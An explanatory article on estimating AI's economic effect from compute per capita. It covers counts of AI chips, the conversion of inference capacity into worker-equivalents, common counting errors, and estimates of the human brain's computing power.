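# Estimating the economic effect of AI from compute per capita

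## What the calculation is and the terms it uses

Compute per capita is the world's AI computing capacity, or the number of AI workers that this capacity could run, divided by a human population. Forecasters use the figure to put a rough size on what AI could do to the economy. They count the world's AI chips, convert the output of those chips into an equivalent number of human workers, and compare the result with the number of people:

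AI worker-equivalents = chips × output per chip ÷ output per human worker

Compute per capita = AI worker-equivalents ÷ population

An AI worker-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches the output of one full-time human worker on tasks the AI can do. The conversion rate is the amount of compute, tokens or money needed to produce one worker-equivalent.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI hardware with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI hardware and models. If we assume that one H100 does the work of one human brain, this hardware amounts to about 20 million AI worker-equivalents. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the ratio of AI worker-equivalents to people is about 0.24%, or one for every 410 people.

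In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed started from the equivalent of 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2024, estimated that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labour, and arrived at 8 million worker-equivalents. That is a little under 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. The ratio is more than three times higher than in the round-number example, despite using a fifth as many chips, because each chip counts as two workers and the population is one-eighth the size.

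### Why count chips as workers

Economies grow partly by adding workers and partly by increasing what each one produces. The world's population grows by a little under 1% a year, and at that rate it would take about eighty years to double. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a chip with the right software could fully replace a worker, the workforce could grow as fast as computing capacity. Epoch AI presents this as the core argument for explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year or more.

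AI systems can also be copied. Each human worker needs years of upbringing and schooling, but a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats this as a source of increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. It argues that AI systems benefit from both innovation and replication, while human workers benefit only from innovation.

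Some people use the calculation for a narrower question, whether AI could speed up AI research. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes the formula as "Compute ÷ Inference per AGI = AGI Population", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. The post estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current AI progress, so even a modest AI population could affect the pace of AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million AI workers, which is a small number compared with the world's workforce but about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies.

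### Terms for the hardware

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured by their total FLOP, and chips by their speed in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, to match how chip makers usually report performance.

Training sets a model's parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns. Inference is running the finished model to do work. The largest estimated training run on record, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the marketed speed of an H100 chip as about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, twenty million H100s would perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half hours.

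Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that its users achieve, which in practice is less than 100%. The assumption that one H100 matches one human brain is based on 50% utilisation and on a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure that Epoch AI uses but calls highly uncertain.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI hardware equal to the computing power of one H100. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The result for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specified rather than measured speeds, and it leaves out differences in how much data chips can hold and how fast they can move it. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck, but forecasters who count AI workers need it for inference.

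A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Producing one takes roughly two FLOP for every parameter in the model. That rule links the hardware to the work, as an early estimate by Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy shows. *Counting AGIs* sets out the steps:

- Davidson put the training of GPT-4 at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware delivering about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
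- With around 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, the model would need about 10¹² FLOP per token, so the same hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second.
- At 10 tokens per second for one human-equivalent, the result is 300,000 copies of GPT-4 working at once.

The estimate assumes that chips run inference as efficiently as they run training. It also counts only the hardware that trained the model, which may be a small part of what a company can use.

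Inference capacity is the amount of model output that a stock of chips can produce per unit of time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates it for the Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, that were sold by the end of 2025. Running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text the model has to read before it answers. That is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on earth. This is also a measure of compute per capita, and it doesn't require an assumption about how much compute is equivalent to a human worker.

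### Terms for the economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that an economy produces in a year. GDP per person is GDP divided by the population. World GDP is somewhat more than $100 trillion, so GDP per person is more than $12,000. When the number of people doubles, twice as many workers produce for twice as many consumers, and GDP per person may not change. AI workers add to output without adding to the population, so whatever they add to GDP raises GDP per person, although the average does not show who receives the income.

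The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land. It gives a quick estimate of how much extra workers add to output. At a labour share of 60%, 1% more workers of the same skill raise output by about 0.6%. Output rises by less than 1% because the stock of machines and buildings has not grown with the workforce. This estimate assumes that wages reflect what workers contribute, and it holds only for small increases in the workforce.

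If the stated assumptions hold, the true quantity cannot be less than its lower bound or more than its upper bound. Writers have used the count of AI workers as both. caseymilkweed treats it as an upper bound, because even if AI could do every white-collar task, the chips of 2024 would have added only about 1% to the knowledge workforce. Epoch AI suggests that the count becomes more meaningful "at least as a lower bound" once AI can replace people across a wide range of tasks, since AI will also do things that no human could. The two positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, but people who quote the count without those assumptions can use it to support either conclusion.

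### Number, range and value

A phrase such as "7 million AI workers" makes it easy to confuse how many workers the chips could run, which tasks those workers can do, and what their work is worth.

The number of AI workers in the estimate depends on the hardware and the conversion rate. More chips raise it, as does software that uses fewer tokens per task, but neither necessarily widens the range of tasks AI can do. Writing about GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that people could do many things AI could not do with any amount of inference compute. An estimate of 7 million AI workers therefore did not mean that AI could take over 7 million jobs, because most jobs include some tasks that a model can do and others that it cannot.

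Even among tasks the model can do, the number of people one AI worker can match varies by task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts 6.8 million AI workers, then argues that their output in writing code and documents could equal that of 68 million to 680 million people. It finds little or no advantage over a person in work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best AI agent at the time completed 72.7% of tasks, against 72.4% for humans, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Applying the coding rate to all office work will greatly overstate the number of people AI can match.

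The value of AI work depends on prices, which a count of worker-equivalents leaves out. caseymilkweed's 8 million worker-equivalents stand for expert software engineers, and one of the studies behind that conversion priced an expert at $143.61 an hour, or about $287,000 a year. At that wage, the 8 million would produce work worth $2.3 trillion, or about 2% of world GDP. At the world's average GDP per person, they would add about $100 billion, or 0.1%. The higher figure is hard to defend because adding 8 million engineers to the 30 million or so human ones that Epoch AI estimates would push down the wage.

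The price of the AI's own output is no more reliable as a measure. Epoch AI gives the example of an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's time and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. The value assigned to that work differs by a factor of 5 to 100, depending on which price a forecaster uses.

### The steps in order

The full procedure has seven steps, and at each of them one choice does most to move the result.

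1. Count the chips. What matters most is which chips belong in the count. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were up and running, and that the five best-equipped AI developers had less than half of the world's supply. Those developers also need part of their share for research and training.

2. Estimate what the chips produce. The choice is between rated speed and the output that users get in practice. For OpenAI's inference, Epoch AI allows for a utilisation of anywhere between 5% and 30%, which on its own makes the answer uncertain by a factor of six.

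3. Choose a conversion rate. A forecaster can compare chips with the human brain or compare AI output with human work. On Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, the brain comparison gives about 100,000 workers where the comparison of output gives 7 million.

4. Divide by a population. The denominator can be everyone alive, everyone in work, or only the people whose jobs resemble what the AI does. It should match the conversion rate: a count in software engineers says little when set against a population that includes children and farm workers.

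5. Project the ratio forward. Here the growth rate decides nearly everything. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares two measures over the same year: computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold. If each pace held for three years, the first would multiply the starting figure by about 18 and the second by about 97.

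6. Turn AI workers into output and growth. The result depends on whether AI can do every job or only some. If only some, the elasticity of substitution matters, which is how easily production can replace one input or task with another. Where replacement is hard, the tasks left to people hold back the rest.

7. Decide whether the result is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither. That turns on which omission is larger. Tasks that AI cannot do pull its true effect below the figure, and work that no number of people could do pushes it above.

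## Counting the chips and the output they can produce

Most chip makers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate the number from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the procedure for Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, the dataset that Emberson used lists about 541,000 Blackwell-generation B300 chips at roughly $43,000 each. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips add about 1.37 million H100-equivalents to the total.

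Prices are the least certain part of this method, because buyers pay different amounts and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers rather than chips. One check on the resulting estimates is a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, but using Huang's numbers for both would raise the world total by less than 1 million H100-equivalents.

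There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings reports. It estimates the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon's count and on outside analysts for Huawei's. In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. The dataset counts all delivered chips, including those not yet installed and those since retired. Retirements probably have little effect on the count so far, since most of the chips are less than two years old.

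A count of AI chips sold is of little use in the calculation without a breakdown by model, because the conversion into H100-equivalents matters as much as the number of units. In the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, and about 329,000 H100s and H200s combined. But an H20 performs only about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the H20s added just 54,000 H100-equivalents.

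In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, Epoch AI had raised this to about 20 million for the end of 2025, which remains the latest world total. Sales have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The world stock about tripled in 2025, so chip makers must have added around 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend that You finds, they would add another 33 million, for a total of roughly 50 million by the end of the year. This total is a projection, not a count, so the figures below all refer to the end of 2025.

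### Who uses the chips

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little and rent from cloud companies. A forecaster estimating how many AI workers a particular developer could run therefore needs figures for the computing power that developer uses, including what it rents.

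Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, but OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses these figures to estimate the number of chips. An H100, with its share of the server and networking equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt can run around 690,000 of them. A Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so one gigawatt can run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The estimate therefore depends on how new OpenAI's chips are, which Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales in each year, and on what the 1.9 GW covers. Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely to cover only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other overheads, it must be divided by 1.1 to 1.7 to get the power used for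 computing.

This method gives OpenAI about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices per chip-hour and got 1.64 million. The capacity and spending figures agree less well for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many chips from Amazon and Google that cost less than Nvidia's.

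Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

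The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and Google rents many of its chips to customers. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's total if 16 million were running at the time, or 51% if only 12 million were. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, open models, image and video generators and scientific models, among other things.

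Only part of each developer's share produces output for customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. An even split would mean that about 870,000 of its H100-equivalents were serving users. In 2024, research took the larger part. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI leaves out the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI did not pay for this capacity and may not be able to redirect it to other work. Including it could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

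### How chips turn operations into tokens

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rule of two FLOP per parameter applies only to the active ones. Kimi K2.6, the open model on which Epoch AI bases its estimate of world inference capacity, has 1 trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion for each token, so a token takes about 64 billion FLOP.

Epoch AI models this system running on Nvidia racks that connect 72 Blackwell chips. One such rack, the GB200 NVL72, has a rated speed of 720 PFLOP/s (720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and can move 576 terabytes of data per second between its memory and its processors. Which of these limits holds back the output depends largely on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer.

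When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all of its tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. The rack loads the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens, which keeps the processors busy. It also stores some intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, so that the model does not have to process the whole prompt again for each token of the answer. The model then writes the answer one token at a time, and the rack has to load the parameters and the cache from memory again for each one.

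This loading takes far longer than the arithmetic. The rack can perform the 64 billion operations needed to write one token in about 0.09 microseconds. The 32 billion active parameters take up 16 gigabytes, at half a byte each, and loading them takes about 28 microseconds. If the rack served only one user, its processors would be idle more than 99% of the time while it wrote the answer.

Operators avoid this waste by serving many users in one batch. Different tokens activate different parameters, so a large batch requires the rack to load the entire 500-gigabyte model, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, but one load serves everyone in the batch. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's simplified formula implies that a rack would write about 109,000 tokens per second with 100 users at a time and about 667,000 with 870. At 870 users the processors have no spare time left, and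 a larger batch only makes each user wait longer.

The formula assumes that the processors start on the next users' prompts while the memory is busy with the current answers. Epoch AI's full model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples writing speed when memory is the limit, but it doesn't speed up the processing of prompts (prefill), so the total gain is closer to 1.6- to 2-fold.

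Longer prompts require more memory and more arithmetic for each user. At 8,000 tokens, each user's cache takes up about 280 megabytes. At 128,000 tokens, it takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches of 110 users take as long to load as the whole model. The arithmetic grows because the model compares each token with those before it, so the number of comparisons rises with the square of the prompt's length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the processors reach their limit at about 130 users instead of 870.

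### Checking the estimate against real chips

These formulas assume full utilisation and ignore delays from software and from communication between chips. To correct for this, Epoch AI used 111 test runs from InferenceX, a collection of benchmark results by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. Epoch AI's model fitted the results best if chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds on each token. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another. These corrections lower the estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second.

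The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack. It also assumes that users accept 35 tokens per second, which is about the slowest speed that feels comfortable. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists a much lower result for another large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the same prompt and answer lengths, each B200 chip produced 255 tokens per second, compared with about 5,600 in Epoch AI's estimate. The conditions differed in that DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the test required 75 tokens per second for each user, and the chips were not in 72-chip racks. Even so, the 22-fold difference is a good reason to treat 400,000 as what a rack could achieve under favourable conditions, not what data centres typically deliver.

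### World capacity

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks, containing 3.4 million chips. The table shows what Epoch AI estimates they could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. In each case the answer is 1,000 tokens long.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Output tokens per month for each person on earth |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 7 million |
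| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 2 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150,000 |

A typical request is somewhat shorter than 8,000 tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000, and long coding sessions can exceed 128,000. A prompt 16 times longer reduces the output by a factor of 40.

The lowest figure is probably too low for AI agents. An agent sends the same growing conversation back to the model many times, and SemiAnalysis notes that servers can reuse the cache for most of it. Epoch AI treats each request as new, so it counts the processing of the full prompt every time. Reusing the cache avoids this repeated processing, although the rack still stores the cache and loads it for every token it writes.

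These racks make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing 20 billion tokens per second by 0.4 gives 50 billion for the full stock, which is generous because older chips such as the H100 cannot use the 4-bit numbers that the estimate assumes. Some chips are also unavailable for inference. If only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are running, the figure drops to between 30 and 40 billion, and if half of those do research, as at OpenAI, it drops to between 15 and 20 billion. For short prompts, 20 billion may be a fair estimate for the whole world, but only because the chips that Epoch AI leaves out roughly offset the unavailable ones.

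The number of tokens the chips can produce also depends on the model. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Developers do not disclose the size of their leading models, but their prices offer a hint. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of the price of OpenAI's models is profit and that Kimi's developer charges little more than its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 would be nearly four times as expensive to run, and the same chips would produce about 5 billion tokens per second instead of 20 billion.

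Actual use is well below the short-prompt capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. If eight out of nine of these are input, people receive about 560 million output tokens per second, or 3% of the 20 billion that the racks could produce with short prompts. Heavier use could change this quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The racks could easily supply this with short prompts, but might not be able to with the longest ones.

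### Dividing the rated speed by FLOP per token

A common shortcut skips all of this and divides the rated speed of the hardware by the FLOP needed for one token. For a GB200 rack, 720 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 64 × 10⁹ gives about 11 million tokens per second. This is 28 times higher than the calibrated figure of 400,000:

| Step | Tokens per second for one rack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed divided by FLOP per token | 11.25 million | |
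| Count only the tokens the model writes | 1.25 million | 9-fold |
| Include attention and memory limits | 640,000 | 2-fold |
| Apply the efficiency of real chips | 400,000 | 1.6-fold |

Most of the gap comes from confusing all the tokens the rack processes with the tokens it outputs. The 11 million includes both prompt and answer tokens. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, only one token in nine is output. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens and the same answer, it would be one in 129. The next reduction comes mostly from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The two-FLOP rule leaves this step out. Only the last reduction, a factor of 1.6, reflects the difference between rated and real performance.

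The same confusion affects estimates of utilisation. The rack reads 3.2 million tokens per second while it writes 400,000. At 64 billion FLOP each, these 3.6 million tokens use 32% of the rated speed, but someone who counted only the output would calculate a utilisation of 3.6%. A forecaster can use either rate, but should apply 32% to all tokens and 3.6% to output tokens alone. A forecaster who starts from the calibrated 400,000 should not apply a utilisation rate, because the figure already includes one.

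Applying the shortcut to all 48,000 racks gives about 660 billion tokens per second instead of 20 billion. Any estimate of the number of AI workers based on output tokens would then be more than 30 times too high.

### Other errors in the count

Chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers. The format BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the rated speed. Mixing these formats can badly distort the count. The 720 PFLOP/s of a GB200 rack, or 10 PFLOP/s per chip, is an FP4 speed, while the H100-equivalent is defined by the H100's FP8 speed of about 2 PFLOP/s. Dividing one by the other makes each GB200 chip count as five H100s instead of 2.5. The error is worse for the newer GB300, which reaches 15 PFLOP/s in FP4 but is no faster than the GB200 in FP8. For the 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, the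 mixed calculation gives 21 million H100-equivalents instead of 8.6 million, a difference of more than half of the world's stock.

Some mixing of 8-bit and 16-bit speeds is unavoidable because some chips do not support 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses 16-bit speeds for those chips, which is reasonable because they would have to run models in the slower format.

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which can matter even when formats are consistent. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

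The chips that developers use for training produce nothing for customers today, so counting them would double the estimate of OpenAI's current output. They belong in an estimate of what a developer could produce if it stopped its research and switched every chip to inference. But a forecast that counts them this way cannot also assume that the same chips are training better models.

Demand also does not keep every chip busy. The chips can produce Epoch AI's totals only if every rack serves full batches day and night, but people use AI more at some hours than at others. Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas at peak times and encouraged them to work at quieter ones. A company with just enough chips for its busiest hour will have idle chips for much of the day, so its average output will be lower than its capacity.

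## Converting compute into people through the human brain

The oldest way to convert computing power into people is to divide it by the computing power of a human brain:

Brain-equivalents = total FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s needed to match one brain

This method produced the earlier figure of 20 million AI worker-equivalents at the end of 2025, by dividing the chips' total of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the figure for the brain.

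### What the brain figure means

Forecasters usually take the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report written for Open Philanthropy. It asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software. Brains do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so nobody can measure this directly. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel and know that this number is enough, though a better design might need far fewer.

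After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. He considers figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

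### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's version has three steps:

- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each one receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
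- In the simplest model, each signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a set amount. A computer can do this with one addition, so the brain needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

In a real synapse, the effect of a signal builds up and fades over time, and one model that Carlsmith cites uses 40 FLOP for this alone. Further computation determines when neurons fire and changes synapses as the brain learns. The top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷, allows 100 FLOP per signal.

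The firing rate matters just as much. Many older estimates used about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate because spikes take energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The assumed firing rate can account for a large disagreement between estimates. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, with all 86 billion neurons firing at their maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. At one spike per second, the same formula gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith.

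Other estimates are higher because they are for simulating the brain in more detail. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the simplest model of a spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, while one that tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane can take more than 1,000. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the simplest model and 10¹⁷ with the more detailed one, before adding the synapses. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a detailed electrical simulation and 10²⁵ for one that includes the chemistry of the cells, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Researchers still do not know which of these details a faithful copy of a brain would need.

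### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

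The scaling is the weak step. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier estimate in which Moravec scaled up the same 10⁹ by number of neurons and got 10¹³. It is also unclear whether the rest of the brain works like the retina, and Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the synapse count.

Landauer's principle limits how much computation the brain can do, because it sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Sharma (2026) calculates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A FLOP involves many erasures, so the limit in FLOP/s is lower still. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but it suggests that a brain could hardly perform the 10²⁵ operations per second given by the highest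 estimates. That figure describes the work a computer would have to do to simulate the brain's chemistry, which may be far more than it needs to do the brain's job.

The last method compares communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimates that signals in the brain cross between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. The supercomputers AI Impacts examined crossed about 1.7 billion connections per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, which AI Impacts has not investigated, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

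Memory could also limit the number of AI workers. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes per brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding one brain would take 1,250 of them, even if a single H100 were fast enough to run it. If every AI worker needed its own memory, the number of workers would be much lower. But copies of one model can share parameters, as they do when a rack serves many users in a batch, so the problem is smaller for AI workers than for simulations of individual brains.

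### How much the choice matters

The table shows how many brains the world's AI chips could run at the end of 2025, assuming the chips together deliver 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Source of the figure | Number of brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 2 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's retina comparison | 200 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | 20 million |
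| 10¹⁶ | Sharma's central figure | 2 million |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | Electrical spikes only, Sandberg and Bostrom | 20,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Cell chemistry included, Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.002 |

Carlsmith's plausible range alone makes the answer uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Most of the ranges for chip numbers span a factor of about two, and the range for OpenAI's utilisation spans a factor of six, so better data on chips would do little to improve a count of brains.

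Recent estimates of the brain's compute still differ. Sharma uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and describes the result as a rough yardstick, not a claim about minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to estimate how many AI systems might one day deserve moral consideration.

### Past counts of the world's computers

Early forecasters used brain estimates to predict when computers would catch up with people. Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. According to Dettmers (2015), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected hardware to match the brain by 2020 and AI to match human intelligence by 2030. The hardware arrived roughly on time. In 2020, about $10,000 bought an Nvidia V100 chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which matches Moravec's 1998 estimate for the whole brain. But no software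 available then could make a V100 do everything a person can do.

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) found that all the world's general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. They compared this with the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, which they put at 10¹⁷ per second. By this measure, the world's computers matched one brain in 1999 and 64 in 2007.

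AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* estimated that the world's computers had a total capacity of between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2015, based mainly on dividing hardware spending by hardware prices. The estimates of the brain's computing power that AI Impacts had collected ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, the world's computers could have run 200 to 1,500 extra human minds. The highest hardware estimate and the lowest brain estimate gave 50 million. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date, but the example shows how widely the result varies with the brain estimate.

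*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) used Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to conclude that the world's hardware could run "100 million simulated workers at most". Erdil and Besiroglu presented this as a weakness in one of their own arguments for explosive growth, since so few workers would add little to the labour already available. Running 100 million workers would require 10²³ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated only about 4 × 10²¹, enough for 4 million brains, and its highest estimate would be enough for fewer than 8 million. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Erdil and Besiroglu included all computing hardware and AI Impacts mostly counted 32-bit operations, which are slower than the 8-bit operations in an H100-equivalent. Even so, 100 million looks like a generous upper limit for 2023.

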